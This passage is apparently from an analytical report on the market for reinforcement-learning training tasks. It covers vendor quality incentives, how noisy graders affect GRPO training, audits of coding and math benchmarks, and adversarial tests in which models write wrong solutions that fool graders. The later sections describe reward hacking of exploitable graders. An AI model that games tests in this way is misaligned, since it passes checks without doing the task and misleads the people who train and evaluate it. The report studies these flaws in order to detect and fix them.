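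With the costs above, the premium is $30 if q is 100%, $120 if q is 25%, and $600 if q is 5%. Suppose a lab buys 400 tasks a quarter at $1,120 each, or $448,000 in total. The vendor could save $240,000 this quarter by being careless with all of them. Its premium is $48,000 a quarter, and that income is worth $960,000 today. A 25% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $240,000, the same amount the vendor would save.

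These figures assume that the business would otherwise continue forever. But a vendor can lose a contract without doing anything wrong, because labs change priorities, move work in-house or run short of money. If each contract has a 25% chance per quarter of ending for such reasons, a dollar expected next quarter is worth 0.75/1.05, or about 71 cents. That is the same as discounting at 40% a quarter instead of 5% (1.05/0.75 = 1.40), which makes all the premiums eight times as large.

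| Detection rate per quarter | Premium if the contract would otherwise continue | Premium if it has a 25% chance per quarter of ending anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 | $240 |
| 25% | $120 | $960 |
| 5% | $600 | $4,800 |

Some of these premiums are more than a lab would pay. If a sound task is worth $1,500 to the lab and costs $1,000 to make, the premium can't be more than $500. A premium within that limit can support careful work only if the detection rate is at least 6% in a lasting relationship, or at least 48% in an insecure one. Klein and Leffler make the general point that a price high enough to guarantee quality can be too high for anybody to want to pay.

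The cost of computing matters here because it makes careless tasks a worse alternative to sound ones. Suppose a careless task sells for the $400 it costs to make and is worth $700 to a lab. The lab gains $300 by buying it, so it will pay no more than $1,200 for a sound task, which leaves room for a premium of only $200. If a careless task wastes so much computing that it is worth nothing, the lab will pay up to $1,500 for a sound one. Expensive computing can therefore raise the premium a lab is willing to pay, but it doesn't raise the detection rate.

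Delay has a similar effect even when discovery is certain. If careless work always comes to light after n quarters, the vendor can cut corners for that long before it loses the customer, and Shapiro's paper implies a premium of ((1 + r)^n − 1)(cH − cL). At 5% a quarter, a delay of one year requires a premium of about $129, close to the $120 for a 25% detection rate. At 40%, it requires about $1,705. A vendor with a secure contract therefore still has an incentive to do careful work when discovery takes a year, but one that expects to be gone by then probably does not. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) concludes more generally that reputation works only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality with a lag.

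### From experience good to credence good

As the detection rate q falls toward zero, the premium needed to keep the vendor careful grows without limit, and at zero no price is enough. A task is purely an experience good at a detection rate of 100% and purely a credence good at zero. Most task defects are probably somewhere in between, and a premium that is enough for one defect may be far too small for another.

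Repeat business can deter some defects in a task and not others. A vendor that earns a premium of $120 per task, with a discount rate of 5% a quarter, has $2,400 of future income at stake for each task it sells per quarter. Suppose it could save $50 by not checking whether the environment stays up under heavy load, and the lab would notice a failure and trace it 80% of the time. The expected loss from skipping the check is $1,920, so the vendor does it. Suppose it could also save $300 by not searching the grader for exploitable errors, and the lab would find and trace the result only 5% of the time. The expected loss is $120, so the vendor skips the search. The vendor could have an excellent reputation for reliable software and still sell graders that a model can exploit.

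A low detection rate also makes it harder for good new vendors to get started. If the lab recognizes careful work at the same rate as careless work, a careful newcomer has to sell at the careless price until the lab notices, losing $600 per task. That takes a year on average at a detection rate of 25% per quarter, and five years at 5%. A startup that can't finance those losses has to copy the careless firms or persuade the lab to inspect its work more closely.

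### Who hears about a bad batch

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers tell each other about cheating at no cost. This assumption could be more realistic for AI labs than for ordinary shoppers, because there are few labs. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that Mercor, one of the largest sellers, depends on the biggest AI companies for its growth. If a vendor sells different tasks to four labs, and each has an independent 25% chance of catching careless work, the chance that at least one catches it is 68%. If that lab tells the others and they all leave, the premium that each must pay falls from $120 to about $44. If each lab's chance of catching it is 5%, the premium falls from $600 to about $162.

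It is less clear whether labs tell each other about bad batches. People in the trade do have ties to other companies. When Deeptune raised $43 million in March 2026, four months before Mercor bought it, its investors included an OpenAI researcher and Mercor's chief executive, according to Fortune (2026). News of a bad batch could travel through connections like these. But a lab that warns a rival about a bad grader helps the rival and reveals what it has been training on. An employee who has invested in a vendor also has a financial reason to keep quiet.

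The threat also fails if a vendor can come back under another name, which Klein and Leffler rule out by assumption. Entry looks fairly easy, since the research firm SemiAnalysis names nine companies that build environments and says there are many others. But if a new vendor has to sell at $400 rather than the full price until it has proved itself, as in Shapiro's model, the owner of a disgraced firm has to pay for a reputation again. A lab that pays every promising startup the full price removes that penalty.

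### What a vendor stands to lose

If both sides know that a contract is the last, no premium on it can secure careful work, because the seller has no later sales to lose. The lab expects careless work and pays accordingly. That makes the previous contract effectively the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each contract before it. Klein and Leffler note that the premium can survive if the two sides know only that the business will end someday. A lab that plans to bring a type of task in-house would therefore do better not to announce the date.

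Sales growth makes a customer's future business worth more to a vendor, and Barber and Denain report that spending on environments has been growing quickly. If a vendor with a 25% chance of losing its contract expects its sales to grow 20% a quarter for as long as it keeps the customer, its effective discount rate falls from 40% to about 17% (1.40/1.20 = 1.17), and the premium at a 25% detection rate falls from $960 to $400. A slowdown in orders would have the opposite effect, and vendors might start cutting corners even if no lab had changed how it checks their work.

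The formula assumes that a careless vendor sells as many tasks as a careful one. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm also increases its output, because careless units are cheap to make and sell at the high price. This is a serious problem for tasks, since several vendors say they struggle to make more of them without losing quality. Suppose a vendor that stops caring can triple its output at the same cost per task, and the lab buys everything it makes. With a 5% discount rate, the premium at a detection rate of 25% rises from $120 to $600. At a detection rate of 5%, no premium is large enough, because each dollar added to the price brings the careless vendor two dollars more this quarter than it brings the careful one, but adds only one dollar to its expected loss. A lab can limit this problem by ordering a fixed number of tasks, and it should probably be wary of a supplier that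 suddenly offers many more.

Vendors can also have something to lose besides the premium. Klein and Leffler show that a firm has more reason to keep quality high if it has spent money it can't recover after its customers leave. Some franchisors, for instance, keep control of the land under a franchisee's shop, so a franchisee who cheats loses the fittings along with the business. A vendor that builds a replica of one lab's internal software might be in a similar position, because nobody else would buy the replica. A vendor that builds a $300,000 replica of Slack has less to lose if it can sell the replica to another lab next month. High salaries add to what a vendor could lose only if it is committed to paying them, and a vendor that hires freelancers for each project can close down at little cost.

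Labs could also undo the premium by bargaining. A lab that needs to pay $1,120 but talks the vendor down to $1,050 saves $70 per task and removes the vendor's reason to be careful. Klein and Leffler's buyers avoid this mistake because they know what careful work costs and refuse offers that are too cheap. A lab may not know what careful work costs, so it couldn't tell whether a price of $2,000 includes a generous premium or the vendor is just inefficient without looking at the vendor's costs.

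The remaining way to reduce the premium is to make careless work more expensive. Shapiro shows that a higher minimum standard lowers the price of good products, because a firm that cheats can't cut its costs as far. If a lab's acceptance checks force even a careless vendor to spend $700 on a task, the saving from careless work falls from $600 to $300 and every premium in the table halves.

Checks before payment can also encourage careful work without repeat business. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends Klein and Leffler's reasoning to a single sale in which buyers sometimes spot flaws. Suppose a carelessly made task is always flawed, and the lab has a 50% chance of noticing and refusing to pay. At a price of $1,200, careful work earns the vendor $200. Careless work also earns $200 on average, because the vendor spends $400 and has a 50% chance of being paid. At any higher price, careful work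 earns more than careless work, even if the lab never buys from the vendor again.

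## The case that labs catch or can tolerate most defects

A lab would not need to pay a premium for quality if it caught nearly every carelessly made task before paying for it, or if its models learned almost as well from flawed tasks as from sound ones. If either is close to true, the worry about hidden defects is mostly misplaced.

### When the buyer knows more than the seller

A lab that buys a reinforcement learning task uses it more than the vendor did, whereas in Akerlof's used-car market the seller has driven the car for years and the buyer has only looked at it. A vendor might try a task 20 times with a model that anyone can rent. The lab trains its newest model on the task, and would make 320 attempts if it reused the task as often as Erdil and colleagues assumed. Suppose a model finds a loophole in the grader in 1% of attempts. The vendor then has an 18% chance of seeing this at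 least once, and the lab has a 96% chance. If only the newest model is skilled enough to find the loophole, the vendor has no chance of seeing it. The lab can also compare the task with similar ones from other vendors and check whether the model improved after training on it.

If labs do know more than vendors, a vendor can't gain much by hiding a flaw, because the lab is better able to see it. The lab can reject bad tasks and buy again from the vendors who made good ones. But a lab could also claim that a sound task was faulty and ask for its money back, and a vendor with a weaker model and no view of the training run couldn't check the claim.

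This argument is about who is in a position to find defects, and a lab in that position can still miss them. A lab won't notice a loophole that turns up in 3 of 320 attempts unless a person or a program reads those attempts. Most of the attempts also come after the lab has paid, so the lab may well end up knowing more than the vendor but learn it too late to refuse the task.

### How a faulty grader can still teach

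Labs surely miss some defects, but a missed defect may not do much harm. Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong attempts and fails 20% of correct ones, and makes these mistakes at random. A correct attempt then scores 0.8 on average and a wrong one scores 0.1, a gap of 0.7. With a perfect grader the gap would be 1. In general the gap is

J = (1 − false negative rate) − false positive rate = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

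Statisticians call J Youden's index. It matters because GRPO compares each score with the group's average, so anything that raises all scores equally drops out and only the gap remains. Take the pivot-table task, with 64 rollouts of which 4 are really correct:

average score = (4 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.1)/64 = 0.144

correct rollout: 0.8 − 0.144 = +0.656 on average

wrong rollout: 0.1 − 0.144 = −0.044 on average

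Both figures are 0.7 times what a perfect grader would give, so the model's average update is in the right direction but 70% as large. This holds even though about 6 of the roughly 9 passes go to wrong rollouts. A correct rollout is still eight times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

When J is zero, correct and wrong attempts score the same on average, so training pushes the model toward neither. For example, a grader that passes 30% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones has a J of zero. When J is negative, wrong attempts score higher on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse. A task with a wrong answer key can have a negative J, because its grader fails every correct attempt and passes any attempt that makes the same mistake as the key.

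Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled this over a whole training run in *Rate or Fate?*. GRPO in its usual form also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. In their analysis, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, but a J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps. By the same rule, a J of 0.7 requires about 43% more. They tested the effect of J's sign by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

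Two graders with the same J can do different amounts of harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that at a J of 0.3, the model of Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader. This is probably because most attempts at hard tasks are wrong, so false positives have more chances to occur. If the pivot-table grader passed 20% of wrong rollouts and failed 10% of correct ones, J would still be 0.7, but about 12 wrong rollouts would pass instead of 6.

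### Experiments with deliberately faulty graders

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and reversed the scores on a random 40% of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. The false positive and false negative rates were therefore both 40%, and J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, was 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no reversals. With scores reversed on half of the problems, J was zero and training failed.

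Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran the most careful tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others, scoring it by the average share of unit tests its programs passed, with a small deduction for answers that contained no code block. The untrained model scored 48.7 out of 100, and training with an accurate grader raised this to a best score of 90.0. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed the scores of a whole group of 16 rollouts. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the average score late in training by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. The best score fell to 81.7 at 40% and 59.9 at 50%. The 20% result comes from four runs, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they found no measurable loss at that level but can't rule one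 out.

They also varied the two error rates separately. These are the best scores from that experiment, with one training run per cell except in the bottom right corner, which averages two records:

| False negative rate | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| 15% | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
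| 40% | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 78.1 |

Four cells have a J of 0.55 (5% and 40%, 15% and 30%, and the reverse of each), and their scores are within 0.6 points of each other. That fits the theory, but the table can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives, because the experiment applied each error to a whole group at once. Every rollout in the group got full marks for a false positive or zero for a false negative. Either way, the rollouts all had the same score, so the model learned nothing from that group. A 50% false positive rate here therefore mostly means that half of the groups drop out, which is much milder than a grader that passes half of the wrong attempts individually.

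The bottom right cell is odd, because J is zero there and the model still gained almost 30 points. This is probably because the deduction for missing code blocks stayed in place, so the model could still learn to finish its programs and format them properly. Plesner and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate those improvements from better coding.

All three authors list Handshake AI, which sells environments, as an affiliation. A seller of graders benefits if customers believe an imperfect grader is good enough. However, the authors are unusually frank about the paper's weaknesses, and their results agree with those of researchers who don't sell tasks.

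Errors that nobody planted can also be harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the original unit tests for the same set of Python problems. Those tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a stricter set rejects, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Training with the original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

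### Correcting for a grader's errors

A lab that knows a grader's error rates can do better than tolerate them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the same relation, which they write as

expected score = J × true score + false positive rate

Their "backward" correction solves this for the true score by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, a pass becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct attempt passes 80% of the time and a wrong one 10%, so their corrected scores average 1 and 0 respectively. The correction's weakness is that as J gets small, dividing by it makes the scores very large and training erratic.

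Cai and colleagues' "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate. With a rate of 20%, each pass counts +0.2 and each fail −0.8. Correct attempts then average zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0) and wrong attempts average −0.7, so the model learns only by moving away from wrong attempts. To estimate the rate during training, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

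Gupta and Joshi report tests of both corrections on four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using six sets of math problems. When the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders' errors, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes another correction, which shrinks the updates from groups where one wrong score could dominate. When the researchers set its assumed error rate to 15%, the model started lower but reached a similar level by step 100.

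### Where the tolerance runs out

Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of about the same size, and it tolerated errors poorly. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model collapsed with reversals on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

One explanation is that Qwen could already do the math. Lv and colleagues also trained it with no answer checking at all, rewarding it whenever it used stock phrases such as "First I need to". It reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before declining. If rewarding phrases gets a model to 70%, the 72% from a grader with 40% reversals says little about how much a faulty grader can teach. By the rule of Rad and colleagues, a J of 0.2 should also have required about five times as many steps, yet performance levelled off within 150. (Lv and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO, so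 the rule may not carry over exactly.)

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that models withstand false rewards on tasks they are already good at. The related Qwen2.5-Math-7B may even have memorized part of MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained it on newly generated calculation problems, it improved steadily only with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, it made either no gains or small, unstable ones. Tolerance of false rewards may therefore not extend to purchased tasks, because a lab buys them mainly to teach a model what it can't yet do reliably.

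The pattern of errors also matters. Lv and colleagues reversed scores for whole questions because they thought errors in individual attempts would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues found that errors in individual attempts were more harmful than errors across whole questions. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1 when they reversed scores for whole questions, 86.4 for individual attempts, and 85.4 for individual unit tests. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but GLM4 9B, a model from another family, showed a similar gap.

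The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why a grading error that affects a whole group can do less harm than errors in individual scores. Suppose all 16 rollouts of a hard task are wrong. If the grader reverses every score, all the rollouts pass, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing false. If it reverses each score independently with a 10% chance, there is an 81% chance that at least one rollout passes, and training then favors that rollout over those that fail.

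Neither pattern closely resembles a defect in a purchased task. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so a reversal in one pass could cancel out in the next, whereas a wrong answer key stays wrong for as long as the lab uses the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested permanent errors by replacing answer keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were wrong, but Llama models did poorly on new problems despite earning high training rewards. In a similar experiment, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang found that performance fell steadily, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%. The forward correction did not help there, even with the true error rates, because it assumes that errors are random.

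Slower learning also becomes a permanent loss if the lab stops training at a fixed date. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also cover, random errors lowered final scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Such a penalty can keep even a long run from catching up, because the errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance closer to the original model. Part of the loss may have come from an unusual setting, since restoring it to normal recovered about 6 points in a short test.

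Defects may also cause harm in subjects the lab isn't testing. After Cai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on math data with uncorrected errors, its score on a science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9. A lab that tracked only math scores would have underestimated the damage.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models doing math or writing short programs. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained an agent on long tasks of the kind vendors sell. J also doesn't cover exploitable errors, because the false positive rate they cause rises during training.

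### When paying for quality would be a waste

Still, these results make testing less valuable for defects that really are random. In the earlier example, $400 of testing added $780 of value, because a flawed task was worth only $200 to the lab instead of $1,500. Suppose a flawed task is worth $1,300, because its grader makes a few random mistakes and the model learns anyway. Testing then adds only $120 (a $200 loss avoided on 60% of tasks), and a lab that paid $400 for it would lose $280. At that price, testing is worthwhile only if a flawed task is worth less than about $833.

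If flawed tasks are worth more than that, vendors should skip the tests, and competition should push the price down to the $600 that an untested task costs. The lemons argument predicted the same outcome, so low prices and untested tasks alone don't show whether the market has failed or labs have sensibly declined to pay for testing they don't need. The lack of a quality premium is a sign of market failure only if defects cost the lab more than preventing them would.

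The cost of computing gives a rough idea of where that line falls. Suppose a lab makes up for a faulty grader by training longer, as Rad and colleagues suggest, and a task normally uses the $2,400 of computing that Erdil and colleagues estimated. A J of 0.9 costs the lab about $270 in extra computing, which is less than the $667 difference between $1,500 and $833, so testing isn't worthwhile. A J of 0.7 costs about $1,030, so testing is worthwhile. The break-even point is a J of about 0.78, or error rates that add up to 22%. If the computing costs only $800, the break-even J is about 0.55. Mechanize offered expensive computing as a reason to buy better tasks, and it also reduces the amount of error a lab should tolerate.

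Even when errors are worth fixing, the lab may be able to fix them for less than the vendor. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model called TinyV, which rechecks only the answers that a rule-based math grader rejects, added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per training step. If the same held for purchased tasks, 6% of $2,400 would be $144 per task, well under the $400 that the vendor would spend on testing, and the lab could use the same checker on every vendor's tasks. But TinyV can only reverse rejections, so it can't catch a wrong attempt that the grader passes. If the model being trained has found a way to repeat that attempt, longer training reinforces the behavior.

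## How many defects a buyer can find before training

A lab wants to find exploitable errors before it pays for training that reinforces them. When a task is delivered, the lab can ask a person to solve it blind, count how often a model passes, read the model's attempts, attack the grader, or run a short training trial. Each check finds some faults easily but is nearly useless against others.

### What each check can reveal

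In a blind solve, a second person attempts the task with the prompt and the software but not the reference solution, and the grader scores the result. If a competent person fails, the task may be impossible, the prompt may leave out something the grader requires, or the grader may reject a legitimate approach. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used blind solves to repair a well-known set of coding tasks. After one engineer edited a prompt, another who had never seen the original worked from the new text alone, and the edit stayed only if their program passed the hidden tests.

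A blind solve reveals almost nothing about false positives, because an expert who does the task properly never learns which wrong answers the grader would also accept. It also tests only one approach. In the pivot-table task, a solver who happens to list the regions alphabetically will pass and won't discover that the grader rejects every other order.

Having a model try many routes through a task costs less than paying an expert for an afternoon. Interviewees told Barber and Denain about a rule that a model must succeed at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, which removes most impossible tasks. Using 128 rollouts instead of 64 also lowers the chance of discarding a sound task that the model solves 2% of the time, from 27% to about 8%. But a success shows only that the grader accepted the model's output, so a task with a lax grader is more likely to pass this check than one with a strict grader.

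A model can also pass an impossible task because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 coding tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model had seen the material in training. A model with internet access can also look up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked the site the solutions came from, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

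Reading the attempts helps a lab tell failures caused by the model from failures caused by the task. Auriel W recommends using them to build a list of failure types, so that the lab can recognize software faults and exclude the affected rollouts from training. Dan and colleagues audited 731 tasks in two ways. In one audit, a language model compared each prompt with its tests and reference solution without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed the results. This flagged 161 tasks. In the other, strong models attempted every task, and a language model read the attempts and judged whether the model or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed. Some defects show up only when a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

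That audit looked for explanations of failures. A false positive is recorded as a success, so finding one requires reading the successes too, which a lab has less reason to suspect. A more direct way to find false positives is an adversarial test, in which a person or a model writes wrong solutions on purpose to see whether the grader accepts them.

A small training run is the best check on whether the software works under heavy use. Dan and colleagues found grading software that started as many as 128 parallel processes for small test files and then crashed. They also found that two common programs for running coding agents wouldn't install on some of the tasks without patches. A vendor that tests its tasks with one such program may therefore see no problem, while a lab that uses another can't run them.

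### What audits of public benchmarks found

Barber and Denain describe a market that operates largely out of public view, so the best-documented evidence on how many faults careful checkers miss comes from public benchmarks. Like a purchased task, a coding benchmark task has a prompt, software and an automatic grader. OpenAI has audited two sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and reported on SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch AI has audited FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and reported the results in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

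| Benchmark | Auditor and date | What they examined | Share with faults | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks out of 500 | at least 59.4% of the 138 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 tasks, 286 of them closely | about 30% | about 10 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | 731 tasks | 66% repaired or removed | about 13 months |
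| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, June 2026 | 350 problems | 42% | about 11 to 15 months |

(For FrontierMath, the time runs from the completion of the two original sets, which the website systems-analysis.ru dates to February and June 2025.)

These percentages measure different things. OpenAI picked its 138 tasks because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to those tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138. They found that 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for behavior that wasn't in the prompt.

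For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 tasks, then reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken. The 66% in the table is higher partly because Dan and colleagues counted every task that needed a task-specific change. For 223 tasks, the change affected only grading files, such as the script that selects which tests to run. Most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements were short additions, such as an exact value or name that the tests already required. Many of these tasks would have scored most attempts correctly before the repair.

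Some faults remain even after careful preparation. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the kinds of fault that the later audit found. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, which didn't come from old code. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By the June update, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

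The long delays in the table partly reflect the tools available at the time. OpenAI observes that flaws are easier to detect now because stronger models can inspect prompts, tests and attempts in more depth. A lab that buys tasks today can use those models on the day it receives them, so it needn't wait 18 months to find what OpenAI found. But the audits still had trouble with false positives. Agents also identified tests that check too little as the main problem less often than engineers did in OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, in 4.1% of tasks compared with 9.4%. The difference is about 39 tasks in the category that matters most for reward hacking.

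### How far the benchmark results carry over

Purchased tasks could be better or worse than these benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks come from the history of open-source projects, where the description, code and tests were written for people who could ask each other questions, so they don't always match. A vendor that writes a task from scratch can avoid some of these mismatches, and a lab that requires a minimum pass rate removes many of the impossible tasks that lower a benchmark's quality. But a vendor working to a deadline may not pay three experts to review each task. Public benchmarks also get unusual scrutiny, because hundreds of people run models on them and complain about the results, while only a few customers may see a private task.

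SWE-bench Pro is more closely connected to the trade than the other two benchmarks. As CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes, Scale AI released it and also sells training data and environments. In its catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, Scale AI tells customers that it builds these to "the same quality standards Scale applies to its public benchmarks". Buyers who read that as an assurance of few defects should know that OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were faulty. Neither that estimate nor the 66% figure can be applied directly to the tasks Scale AI sells, because the benchmark's tasks were a particular set from 11 code repositories, the company may have improved its checks since, and the catalogue includes many other kinds of work.

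The repair also shows how many problems can remain after tasks pass an audit. An automated audit by Dan and colleagues flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 tasks passed. The next two audits, the ones that compared reading tasks with reading attempts, flagged 200 tasks. Engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of these. A final review led to changes in 340 more tasks, 323 of which neither of those two audits had flagged.

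### Attacking the grader

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked whether the graders for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified accept wrong solutions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran them in each task's own software and compared every passing solution with the reference solution, by reading the code and by running both on the same inputs. For 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the grader accepted a solution that behaved differently from the reference.

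When Rajan replaced Sonnet 4 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models could see part of the reference solution. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. A solution that differs from the reference can also be a legitimate alternative, so Rajan reports a stricter count that includes only solutions that differ on a case the prompt describes. By that count, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The same 49 graders can look 8% or 58% faulty, depending on the attacker and the definition. A low rate advertised by a vendor isn't very informative unless the vendor also names the model that carried out the attack.

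An audit can also raise false alarms. The first version of Rajan's paper reported a rate of 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi cite as 28.5%. Rajan later found that three of the 14 tasks behind that figure had accepted only the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference solution, 31% of its supposedly wrong solutions that passed were the reference fix. A lab that counted these as defects would wrongly blame vendors whose graders work.

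Sonnet 4's attacks on 50 tasks cost $1.43, or about 3 cents per task, which is negligible next to the price of $200 to $2,000 per task. A vendor can't reasonably cite the cost of model use as a reason for not running such attacks.

Repairs look just as cheap but are harder to confirm. Gupta and Joshi repeat the first version's result that an automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. In that procedure, one language model wrote extra tests to block incorrect solutions, and another judged whether each repair had worked. When Rajan ran the new tests, only two of the eight tasks that were actually faulty had been repaired. The other three were false alarms. Part of the shortfall came from a bug that had aimed the tests at the wrong solutions. In a run without that bug, the judging model counted seven repairs, and running the tests confirmed one.

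In the $3.60 run, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution. Adding such a test to a grader replaces a false positive with a false negative. Even with only two successes, the run cost $1.80 per repaired task, excluding people's time and computing. The difficulty is finding out which two worked, which requires running each test on both a right and a wrong solution. Rajan ran both checks throughout a later version and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions found in one training set.

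Results elsewhere are just as uneven. Gupta and Joshi report that stronger safeguards reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% in one test of models that use tools, without lowering their task completion rate. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found 323 exploitable environments in five coding benchmarks, then alternated between attacks and repairs. This reduced the success rate of publicly reported attacks from 62% to 0% on one benchmark, but the success rate of known attacks fell only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from another.

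SWE-bench Pro still had defects after 23 engineers spent 404 hours on its flagged tasks. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired release, and 23 of them accepted a wrong solution. The rate for the full release could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Sonnet 5.5 made only one attempt at each task with the tests hidden and one with the tests visible, so a more persistent attacker would probably find more defects.

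These rates overstate how often a model will find a loophole when nobody has asked it to look for one. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, the same kind of attack worked on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing solutions from leading models (0.9%) as wrong. Language models made the final judgments in both counts. A model in training falls between a deliberate attacker and a model that is only trying to solve the task, because nobody tells it to cheat but it gets a reward whenever cheating works.

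### Why a larger sample is not enough

To save money, a lab may prefer to check only a sample of tasks closely. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent about two hours on each flagged task. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, reviewing 60 tasks at that pace would cost $12,000, under 3% of the $448,000 contract for 400 tasks in the earlier example. Reviewing all 400 would cost $80,000.

Suppose 5% of the tasks are faulty and the lab picks 60 at random from a large supply. If the reviewers recognize every fault they see, the chance that they find none is

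0.95^60 = 4.6%

Now suppose they recognize only 30% of the faults in front of them. Each task then has a 1.5% chance of being faulty and of giving itself away, so the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.30)^60 = 0.985^60 = 40%

The 30% is an assumption, but not an overly pessimistic one. In the repair of SWE-bench Pro, an audit of attempts at the tasks flagged 54 of them, and reading the tasks without running them caught only 15 of those 54 (28%).

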